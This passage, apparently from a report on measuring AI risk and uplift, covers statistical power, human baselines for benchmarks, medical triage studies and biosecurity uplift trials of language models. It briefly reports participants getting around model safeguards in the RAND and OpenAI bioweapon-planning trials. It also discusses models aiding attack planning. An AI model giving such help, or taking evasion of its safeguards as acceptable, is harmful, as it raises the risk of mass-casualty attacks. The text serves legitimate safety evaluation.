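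In the last step, a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. This process, called a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible yearly harm with and without AI.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It distinguishes efficacy uplift (the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it) from volume uplift (the same ratio for the number of attempts). In the earlier invented example, where harm rose from $10 million to $24 million a year, volume uplift is 1.5 and efficacy uplift is 1.6. A controlled trial could detect the efficacy uplift but would miss the volume uplift, because the researchers decide how many people take part and what they attempt.

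In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. The paper calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, with good reason. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, and a language model playing five different experts estimated the others. On the scenario that both estimated, the humans predicted much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. AI appeared to reduce harm in two scenarios, but this may be partly because the language model tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had. The method also leaves out the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack once it becomes easier, and it probably underestimates rare, enormous losses.

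The same reasoning can convert a biosecurity trial result into expected deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers AI that raises the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A trial could measure the 10-point increase, but the other inputs come from historical cases and expert judgment. If the average epidemic killed a tenth as many people, the same uplift would mean 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

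### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no effect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the AI had no effect. A study can fail to find a significant difference because the AI has no effect or because the study is too small. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed at a task without AI and 10 of 100 succeed with it. The difference is 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +12. The result is not significant, but it is consistent with AI more than tripling the success rate.

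Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here a is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and b is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, a study needs about 430 people per group. One biosecurity laboratory trial had 153 participants in total, and a study of that size with two equal groups would detect such a rise only about one time in five.

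*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies of this kind will be too small to have adequate statistical power, and recommends combining their quantitative results with qualitative observations. Watching participants can show where the AI helped or misled them, but it can't rule out a moderate effect that a small study would miss.

Researchers disagree about which mistake to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, to avoid overlooking a dangerous model. In the same example, that takes about 715 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. At 80% power, that takes about 730 people per group. Meeting both standards would take about 1,090. If researchers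 adopt the stricter significance level but keep 430 people per group, they will miss the rise from 5% to 10% about half the time.

Much of this conflict goes away if a developer has to show that uplift is small, rather than merely fail to detect it. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and assume that the true difference is at least that large. They declare the two conditions equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions, which normally means that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. A non-inferiority test checks only the harmful direction, so it can show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. A false positive in these tests is a false declaration of safety, so a strict significance level protects the public.

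A small study can't easily pass a non-inferiority test. If exactly 5 of 100 people succeed in each group, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 5.1 points either side of zero, just too wide for a 5-point margin. With a true success rate of 5% in both groups, a test with 80% power needs about 235 people per group for a 5-point margin and about 1,470 for a 2-point margin. The larger margin requires fewer people but would allow the success rate to almost double.

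*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an example comparing two training methods whose results vary from run to run. The observed difference was 0.0056, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, so the data were consistent with equivalence and with a meaningful difference in either direction. An 80% power to show equivalence would have required 12 runs per method if the methods were truly equal, but about 42 if the true difference was the one observed.

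Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers' arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use often rest on its being "no worse than baseline", even though nobody ever formally certified the human or automated process that serves as the baseline. Such a claim needs a margin, enough data to support it, and separate evidence that the old process was acceptable.

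European pesticide guidelines require equivalence tests to show that a product doesn't shrink honeybee colonies too much. Small field trials often fail these tests, so a harmless product can be judged "high risk". Some researchers therefore proposed changing the baseline, so that treated colonies are compared with the lower end of the 90% confidence interval around the control group's average instead of the average itself. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) argues that frequent failures are to be expected with small samples, and that larger samples would solve the problem. The proposed baseline would also make the test easier to pass with poor data, because a smaller or noisier control group has a wider interval, and treated colonies could then shrink further and still pass.

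## Comparing model scores with the scores of human experts

When an AI model and a group of people take the same test separately, researchers can reuse the human scores for each new model, which helps keep the comparison cheap. According to a post from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, one such test in virology cost about $0.4 million, compared with $1.9 million for a randomized laboratory trial. However, LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost more than either, at $2.9 million. If a test helps to rule out danger only while models do worse than experts, it also loses much of its value once they do better.

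### How researchers build a human baseline

The comparison depends heavily on which experts take the test. A model that beats family doctors on questions about rare cancers may lose to oncologists. Researchers also have to decide whether the experts may search the web, ask colleagues or take as long as they like. Pay matters too, since a flat fee per question rewards people for hurrying, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check their work.

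There are several ways to score a group of experts. Suppose three experts each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 70%, but their majority answer is right about 78% of the time. A model that scores 75% does better than each expert but worse than the three voting together.

Readers can only judge these choices if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers should also describe any differences between the test the people took and the one the model took. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark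 evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. The companies reported many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all three reports.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and applied it to 115 published ones. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, even though developers often call their models "super-human". Some of those models may be better than people, but readers can't tell from a poorly documented baseline how much better they are or which people they outperform.

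### What "outperformed 94% of experts" means

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, has one of the more careful baselines. The test covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. After review, editing and trials with non-experts, 322 questions remained, and 221 of them included an image.

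Virologists each answered a set of questions matched to their stated areas of expertise. They averaged 22.1% with internet access. OpenAI's o3, then the strongest model tested, scored 43.8%.

These two averages come from different sets of questions, because o3 answered every question and each virologist answered only some. o3 was therefore also compared with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and it did better than 94% of them. If a virologist got 4 of 20 questions right, o3 would have done better whether it got 5 or 9 of the same 20 right, so the 94% doesn't measure how large the margins were.

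The virologists got questions matched to their specialties, which favored them and makes o3's result more impressive. But o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. It gave about twice as many correct answers as the average virologist, but only 28% fewer wrong ones. A written test also doesn't reproduce everything a virologist would do about a failed experiment, such as running it again with one thing changed.

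The models showed a worrying ability to answer questions about laboratory work, but they did not help anyone fix an experiment as part of the test. Some readers still took the result to be about laboratory work itself. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported that several models now outperformed most experts "in troubleshooting practical work in wet labs".

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. Over that period, the best score on the virology test's text-only questions more than quadrupled, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

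Developers were still using the test in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results on a 279-question version, but leaves out the 172 questions that need images and warns readers not to apply the result to the whole test. The report also covers a companion test on human pathogens, and says that the human score there comes from sets of questions matched to each expert. The model's overall score and that human score therefore come from different sets of questions. If the experts' questions happened to be harder, comparing the two scores would make the model look better than it is.

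Other new tests involve hundreds of experts but give no human score for comparison. For *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 research tasks in the life sciences from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, 173 scientists wrote the tasks and another 453 experts reviewed them. Liu, Ho and colleagues report that the best of five models passed 36.1% of the tasks, earning at least 70% of the points on each. That is not necessarily a low score, since on another test expert virologists scored only 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The reviewers' overwhelming agreement that the *LifeSciBench* tasks were realistic is good evidence that they are, but it gives little indication of how many a working scientist would pass.

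### Doctors without search engines or colleagues

In 2025, Microsoft reported that an AI system, MAI-DxO, had diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as experienced doctors. It has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the panel's work.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a diagnostic benchmark. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the file doesn't mention, the model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test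 was irrelevant. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked through the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published too late to be in the models' training data. The doctors got 19.9% right and ordered tests and visits costing an average of $2,963 per case. One version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for about $2,400 per case, and the most accurate version got 85.5% right for $7,184. OpenAI's o3 without MAI-DxO got 78.6% right for $7,850. MAI-DxO therefore mainly saved money, and most of the advantage over the doctors came from the underlying model.

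Nori and colleagues did not let the doctors use search engines, language models or any other online source. The published cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines now show AI summaries, which would have let AI into the human baseline. They also wanted to measure what doctors know without help.

A model's training covers far more medical writing than any doctor can remember, but doctors normally make up for this by looking things up and asking specialists. The 21 participants in the study by Nori and colleagues could do neither. All were generalists (17 in primary care and 4 in hospitals), and none could refer a patient to anyone else. The researchers acknowledge these limits and ask whether such a system should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. The answer key favors the hospital team, because the journal can print a diagnosis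 only after somebody has made one.

No group of doctors had the missing tools, so their effect is unknown. Doubling the doctors' accuracy would have brought it to about 40%, still only half of MAI-DxO's score. Search alone probably would not have closed that gap, though the right specialist might have come much closer on any given case. A fairer test would use unpublished cases and let doctors search and refer patients as usual, but researchers would still have to keep AI summaries out of the search results.

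Some other conditions also favored MAI-DxO. The doctors had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent about 12 minutes on each. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO combined the conclusions of several panels, while every doctor worked alone. The best doctor scored 41%, twice the average, so comparing MAI-DxO with a very good doctor instead of a typical one changes the result considerably.

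The "four times" figure also depends on how hard the cases were, since no system could be four times as accurate as doctors who got more than 25% right. The test also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so it couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who only had a cold.

### An error rate with nothing to compare it to

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York were testing its advice on how urgently patients need care (triage). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that in 52% of emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately.

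The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one that gave only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as insurance. The chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct levels using published guidelines and agreed closely with one another.

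Ramaswamy and colleagues write that "no experienced clinician would delay" the cases the chatbot missed, but they didn't test this by giving the cases to clinicians who hadn't seen the answers. They also didn't have anyone try the cases with a search engine. The three physicians agreed closely on the answers when they had guidelines in front of them, but this doesn't show how often a nurse on a telephone line would reach the same answers. The study therefore measures how far the chatbot departed from a fixed standard, and doesn't establish whether patients would have been safer without it.

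The 52% also rests on very few cases. It represents 33 of 64 responses, all from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. Pooling the old and new cases would lower the error rate to 17%, though the chatbot may have changed in the two and a half weeks between the tests. Neither percentage estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also include the comment that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if changing the patient's race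 or sex hardly affects the answer.

The most detailed criticism is about the test's format. The prompt told the chatbot to pick one letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six leading models in four formats. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. The table shows how often the models recommended less urgent care than the emergency department on the four versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

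| Wording of the case | Model picks a letter | Model answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Two AI judges converted the written answers into letters. On the rewritten cases, every answer they marked as too low was only one level too low, typically a recommendation to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, the models usually added that the patient should go to the emergency department if a home test gave a bad result or couldn't be done. The judges had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they often counted these answers as misses.

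Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring, because the models produced new answers in each format. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but they withdrew this as a general claim after the larger experiment pointed the other way. They also asked a physician to review a sample of answers, and the physician did not agree that the asthma case had to go straight to the emergency department. One physician's opinion doesn't overturn the guidelines, but much of the original headline error rate depends on this single entry in the answer key. Without the asthma case, the rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%.

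OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The company had also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will use it for emergencies despite the disclaimer. They chose a fixed format so that others could reproduce the result, and they expect real users to get worse advice because they describe their symptoms less completely. OpenAI's objection is a fair reason not to treat 52% as the rate for real patients, but it is not evidence that the real rate is lower.

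Other studies have given clinicians and chatbots the same triage cases. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o chose the same level of urgency as physicians for 76.1% of children, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3, another chatbot. Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure of accuracy, however, and a baseline from one study doesn't apply to all triage. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites comparisons in which physicians and nurses were more accurate than AI tools. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the physician Sumant Ranji also says he thinks clinicians are still better than AI at real triage.

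A test against an answer key can expose a serious fault even without human scores. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases and asked them to rate their confidence. The chatbots rated an emergency as something less urgent 23 times, always with high confidence. Users could not have spotted these mistakes from the confidence ratings, regardless of how well psychiatrists would do on the same cases.

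### From a model's score to a person's result

For several years, low scores were a useful argument that a model was safe. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory methods is unlikely to teach them well. According to METR's post, companies could use this argument until their models outscored experts on most biology tests.

A high score is weaker evidence of what users will achieve with a model. The same post describes a 2025 laboratory trial in which access to AI models did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks, a result that surprised many experts. One possible reason is that 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to a model. More than two thirds of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test included an image, so the models' scores on those questions did not depend on a novice thinking to upload one.

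Novices with AI help have outscored experts on some written biology tasks, but chatbots have identified medical conditions better on their own than members of the public have when using them. The models' own scores would not have been enough to predict this difference.

Comparing scores is most informative when the system will work alone on the kind of material it was tested on. For example, software might sort written referrals before any doctor reads them. A hospital considering such software would want scores from the staff who sort the referrals now, tested with access to their usual records and colleagues.

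## Biosecurity experiments on planning and knowledge

Everyone in the biosecurity experiments of 2023 used a language model. Since then, researchers have compared people who have a language model and the internet with people who have only the internet. In most of these trials, participants produce written work, such as answers to biology questions or plans for an imaginary attack, so they don't have to handle anything dangerous.

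### The trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study in which teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a large biological attack. The attackers in its four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Every team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member.

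Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology would work, and the security specialists judged whether the group could carry out the operation. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, which penalizes a plan with one fatal weakness. A plan that scored 9 from the security specialists and 1 from the biologists would get 3 overall, while a simple average would give it 5.

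Internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. The difference was far from statistically significant, and no plan reached the range that RAND called satisfactory. But the main comparison included only four internet-only teams. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so the trial could not rule out that the models raised scores by more than a fifth.

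The makeup of the teams seemed to matter more than the models. RAND added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third was skilled at getting around the models' restrictions, and its plan scored highest. Based on chat logs and interviews, its success seems to have come from careful reading of published research rather than from the model. The experts also scored its plan without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

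One of the two models refused so many questions that its users mostly went back to Google. The trial is therefore informative about those models with their safeguards on, but much less informative about what an unrestricted model would have added.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. Each participant worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The students with GPT-4 used the ordinary version, while the experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Participants had up to five hours and typically needed about three.

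Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks. They graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, each from 1 to 10, without knowing who had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard the participants found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant and called the effect on accuracy "at most a mild uplift".

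The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or only because their version of GPT-4 didn't refuse. The trial can't separate these explanations because no expert used the ordinary version and no student used the research version. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

The internet-only groups also did better than one might expect of people without AI. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had realized, which leaves less for a model to add. Because bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI thought the main obstacle was more likely to be laboratory access or expertise than information.

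### Whether OpenAI's correction hid an effect

Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, testing each comparison at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference.

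Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction is meant for researchers who search through many unplanned comparisons and report whichever stands out. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and Marcus thought a single uncorrected test should answer it.

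Marcus is right about total accuracy, provided OpenAI would have chosen that test before seeing the results. If completeness or speed had improved instead, someone could have argued for testing only that measure. Marcus asks for a follow-up with more experts and one test registered in advance, which would settle the dispute.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compares to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same experts did all five tasks, so if the stronger ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised its scores on every task.

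Marcus also points to a task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He interprets this as a possible fourfold increase in success. But if GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five high scorers would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

The most reasonable reading is that GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, but the trial was too small to show how much. OpenAI came close to this view, writing that the research version may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and that missing a real danger can do far more harm than raising a false alarm. For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report results both with and without such corrections. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, treated the RAND and OpenAI reports as useful mainly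 for designing better studies.

Developers replaced the models in both trials long ago, so the results are weak evidence about the risk today. OpenAI later reached a different judgment about a newer product, ChatGPT Agent. According to *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI classified it as having "High capability" in biology, meaning it saw a risk of the product meaningfully helping novices create biological threats.

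Meta ran a similar comparison in cybersecurity, listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 62 of its employees attempted hacking challenges both with and without a language model. Meta reported no significant difference in how many they completed, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no published figures for the size of the effect. Using the same people in both conditions removes differences in skill between groups, but if everyone works without the model first, gains from practice can be mistaken for gains from the model.

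### Novices with the models of 2025

A more recent trial found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI from one task to the next. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, each in only one of the two conditions.

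Participants in the AI condition could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. They could check one model's answer against another's, as a real attacker might. Participants in the control condition could search the web but could not use AI summaries.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This overstates the effect because 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large effect, a gain of 12 percentage points to about three and a half times the control level.

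Novices with AI did better than controls on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was a long virology design task, on which controls scored 58.2% and people with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed much of the AI's advantage. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and a control group with a good reading list would have narrowed the gap. But this explanation is a guess, because only about 15 people attempted the design task.

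#### The comparison with experts

Four of the eight task sets also had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four. The table shows the results for the Virology Capabilities Test and two similar tests, on human pathogens and on molecular biology. In all three, people must pick out every correct statement from a list.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Difference |
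|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 27.7% | 22.2% | +5.5 points |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% | +10.3 points |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% | −7.2 points |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on each of these three tests, three to six times as long. On the other written tests, the novices had up to 90 minutes for LAB-Bench, 4 hours for Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions from many fields) and 6 hours for World Class Biology. They had up to 5 to 13 hours for the coding and design tasks. Whichever task set was used for the fourth comparison with experts, the novices were allowed at least three times as long.

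Extra time alone doesn't explain the scores of the novices with AI. Controls had the same 90 minutes and got only 5.1% of the virology questions and 10.4% of the human pathogen questions right. Their scores barely improved as they worked. Novices with AI improved over time on most tests, including the one on human pathogens, so part of their lead over the experts on that test may come from the longer time limit.

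Zhang and colleagues already have data for a fairer comparison. The novices recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, and the first guess would be a better match for an expert's answer after half an hour. The experts would still be working without AI, though. The existing comparison shows that a novice with AI can match a specialist without it on some written questions. It doesn't show that expertise no longer matters, because an expert with AI might do better than either.

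#### When the models did better alone

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, AI alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The two were almost equal on human pathogens. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI did better, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1% alone.

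Many novices evidently ignored or altered correct answers. Most tried to check the models' answers, which is sensible in daily life but can lower the score of someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so the trial may understate the possible uplift.

An AI system read the written comments of participants who had used AI and found no complaint about safeguards from 89.6% of them. Zhang and colleagues write that these participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards, but some may not have complained because they never ran into a safeguard. An ordinary-looking question about a failed experiment, for example, may not trigger one. When the researchers gave the virology design task directly to four models, two refused most or all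 of the prompts.

The trial's main weakness is its small size. Only ten people did all the written tests, so a few unusually good or bad users of AI could have shifted the results, even though they answered many questions. The models are also more than a year old. Newer ones would probably raise the scores of novices with AI, but the tasks would still be questions and exercises on a screen.

### Anthropic's trials before release

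Anthropic runs uplift trials before releasing some of its models and describes the trials in system cards, the documents it publishes with each model. In several trials, participants write a plan or protocol, and experts look for mistakes that would make it fail. This task is closer to the threat than answering test questions, although the public knows less about how Anthropic ran the trials.

The table shows the uplift ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected from two system cards.

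| Model | Plan to acquire a bioweapon (May 2025) | Reconstructing a virus (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 1.97 |

In the May trial, only the ratio for Opus 4 was statistically significant. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in such trials was one reason Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than earlier models.

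The headline figure fell from 2.5 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 because the task changed. The November trial tested both models on the same task, and Opus 4.5 had the higher ratio, so the lower headline figure does not show that it was safer.

Vaccaro and colleagues could not find the number of participants for either trial, but they did find it for two other Anthropic trials. In one, 30 people in three groups of 10 answered questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the other, 24 people in three groups of 8 worked on a task about acquiring an infectious virus. Anthropic reported no significant effect in either of these two trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no figures for the results. Trials with groups this small will usually miss anything short of a very large effect.

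Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published trials but give no numerical result for four of them, all of which found no significant effect. Of the nine, only OpenAI's 2024 trial has public data. Readers therefore know most about the trials in which developers published a ratio, and can't check how much uplift the others could have ruled out.

Anthropic described two uplift trials it ran for Claude Mythos Preview in an April 2026 system card. Participants wrote a virology protocol in the first and a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario in the second. Critical failures were mistakes serious enough to stop a protocol from working. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the second trial, the judges found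 no plan that both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed.

The protocols written with Opus 4.6 contained more fatal mistakes than those written with its predecessor. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful on this task, but a small trial can easily produce a gap of one mistake by chance, and the improvement from 5.6 to 4.3 is not much larger.

The wiki entry *Claude Mythos Preview* gives the internet-only group's average as 11.6 critical failures. The entry's figures are best treated as approximate, because it gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 while the other summary gives 6.6.

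Anthropic also asked experts to probe Mythos Preview for dangerous help and rate how much it added. According to another online summary titled *Claude Mythos Preview*, their median rating was 2 out of 4, and none gave the top rating. They found that the model saved experts time but over-engineered its plans and judged feasibility poorly.

Anthropic's conclusions became less reassuring with the next generation. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons. It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The relevant baseline for such attackers is a capable team with its own specialists and laboratory,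 rather than a control group of novices with a search engine. Such a team is much harder to recruit for a trial.

### From a high ratio to a workable plan

Zhang and colleagues' result on the Virology Capabilities Test looks very different depending on the comparison. Novices with AI got 5.4 times as many questions right as novices without it, which suggests a dramatic increase in ability. They also beat the experts by 5.5 points, at least with the longer time limit, which suggests a modest lead. But they still got 72% of the questions wrong, so it is hard to imagine them carrying out a complicated project unaided.

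The ratio is large partly because the controls scored so low, and the error rate is high partly because the test's questions were deliberately hard. The comparison with experts gives some indication of whether scarce knowledge still holds novices back. None of these figures measures how close anyone came to a workable plan, because a person can answer several questions correctly and still fail to connect the answers.

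Counting critical failures is a more direct measure. If the internet-only group averaged 11.6 per protocol, access to Mythos Preview reduced them by 63%. The average protocol written with the model still contained more than four, any one of which would have stopped it from working. The model alone scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for experts.

A developer could fairly cite the remaining mistakes as evidence of safety for the protocols in the trial, but the average number of mistakes is a poor guide to how often someone will make none. If mistakes occur at random and independently, about 1 protocol in 740 would contain none at an average of 6.6 mistakes per protocol, and about 1 in 74 at an average of 4.3. Reducing the number of mistakes by a third would make a flawless protocol ten times as likely. At an average of 2, more than 1 in 8 would be flawless.

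Real mistakes are unlikely to be this evenly spread. Flawless protocols would be more common than these figures imply if weaker participants make most of the mistakes, and rarer if there are some mistakes that nearly everybody makes. In either case, a small trial would tend to miss the rare successes. If 1 protocol in 74 were flawless, ten participants would have an 87% chance of producing none.

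## Biosecurity experiments in the laboratory

Someone working from a flawless written protocol may still contaminate a sample, misread an instrument or fail to notice that their cells are dying, and a written test would not detect these errors. Avoiding them takes what biologists call tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgment that people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. A chatbot may teach this poorly, so it could greatly improve people's plans without helping them much in the laboratory.

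Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn to measure and transfer small amounts of liquid within weeks, even without a teacher, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They also point out that about 131,500 people earned degrees in biology and biomedicine in the United States in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. But most of those graduates had instructors to correct them. Two studies have tested what beginners can do without a course or a teacher.

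### A pilot with ten people

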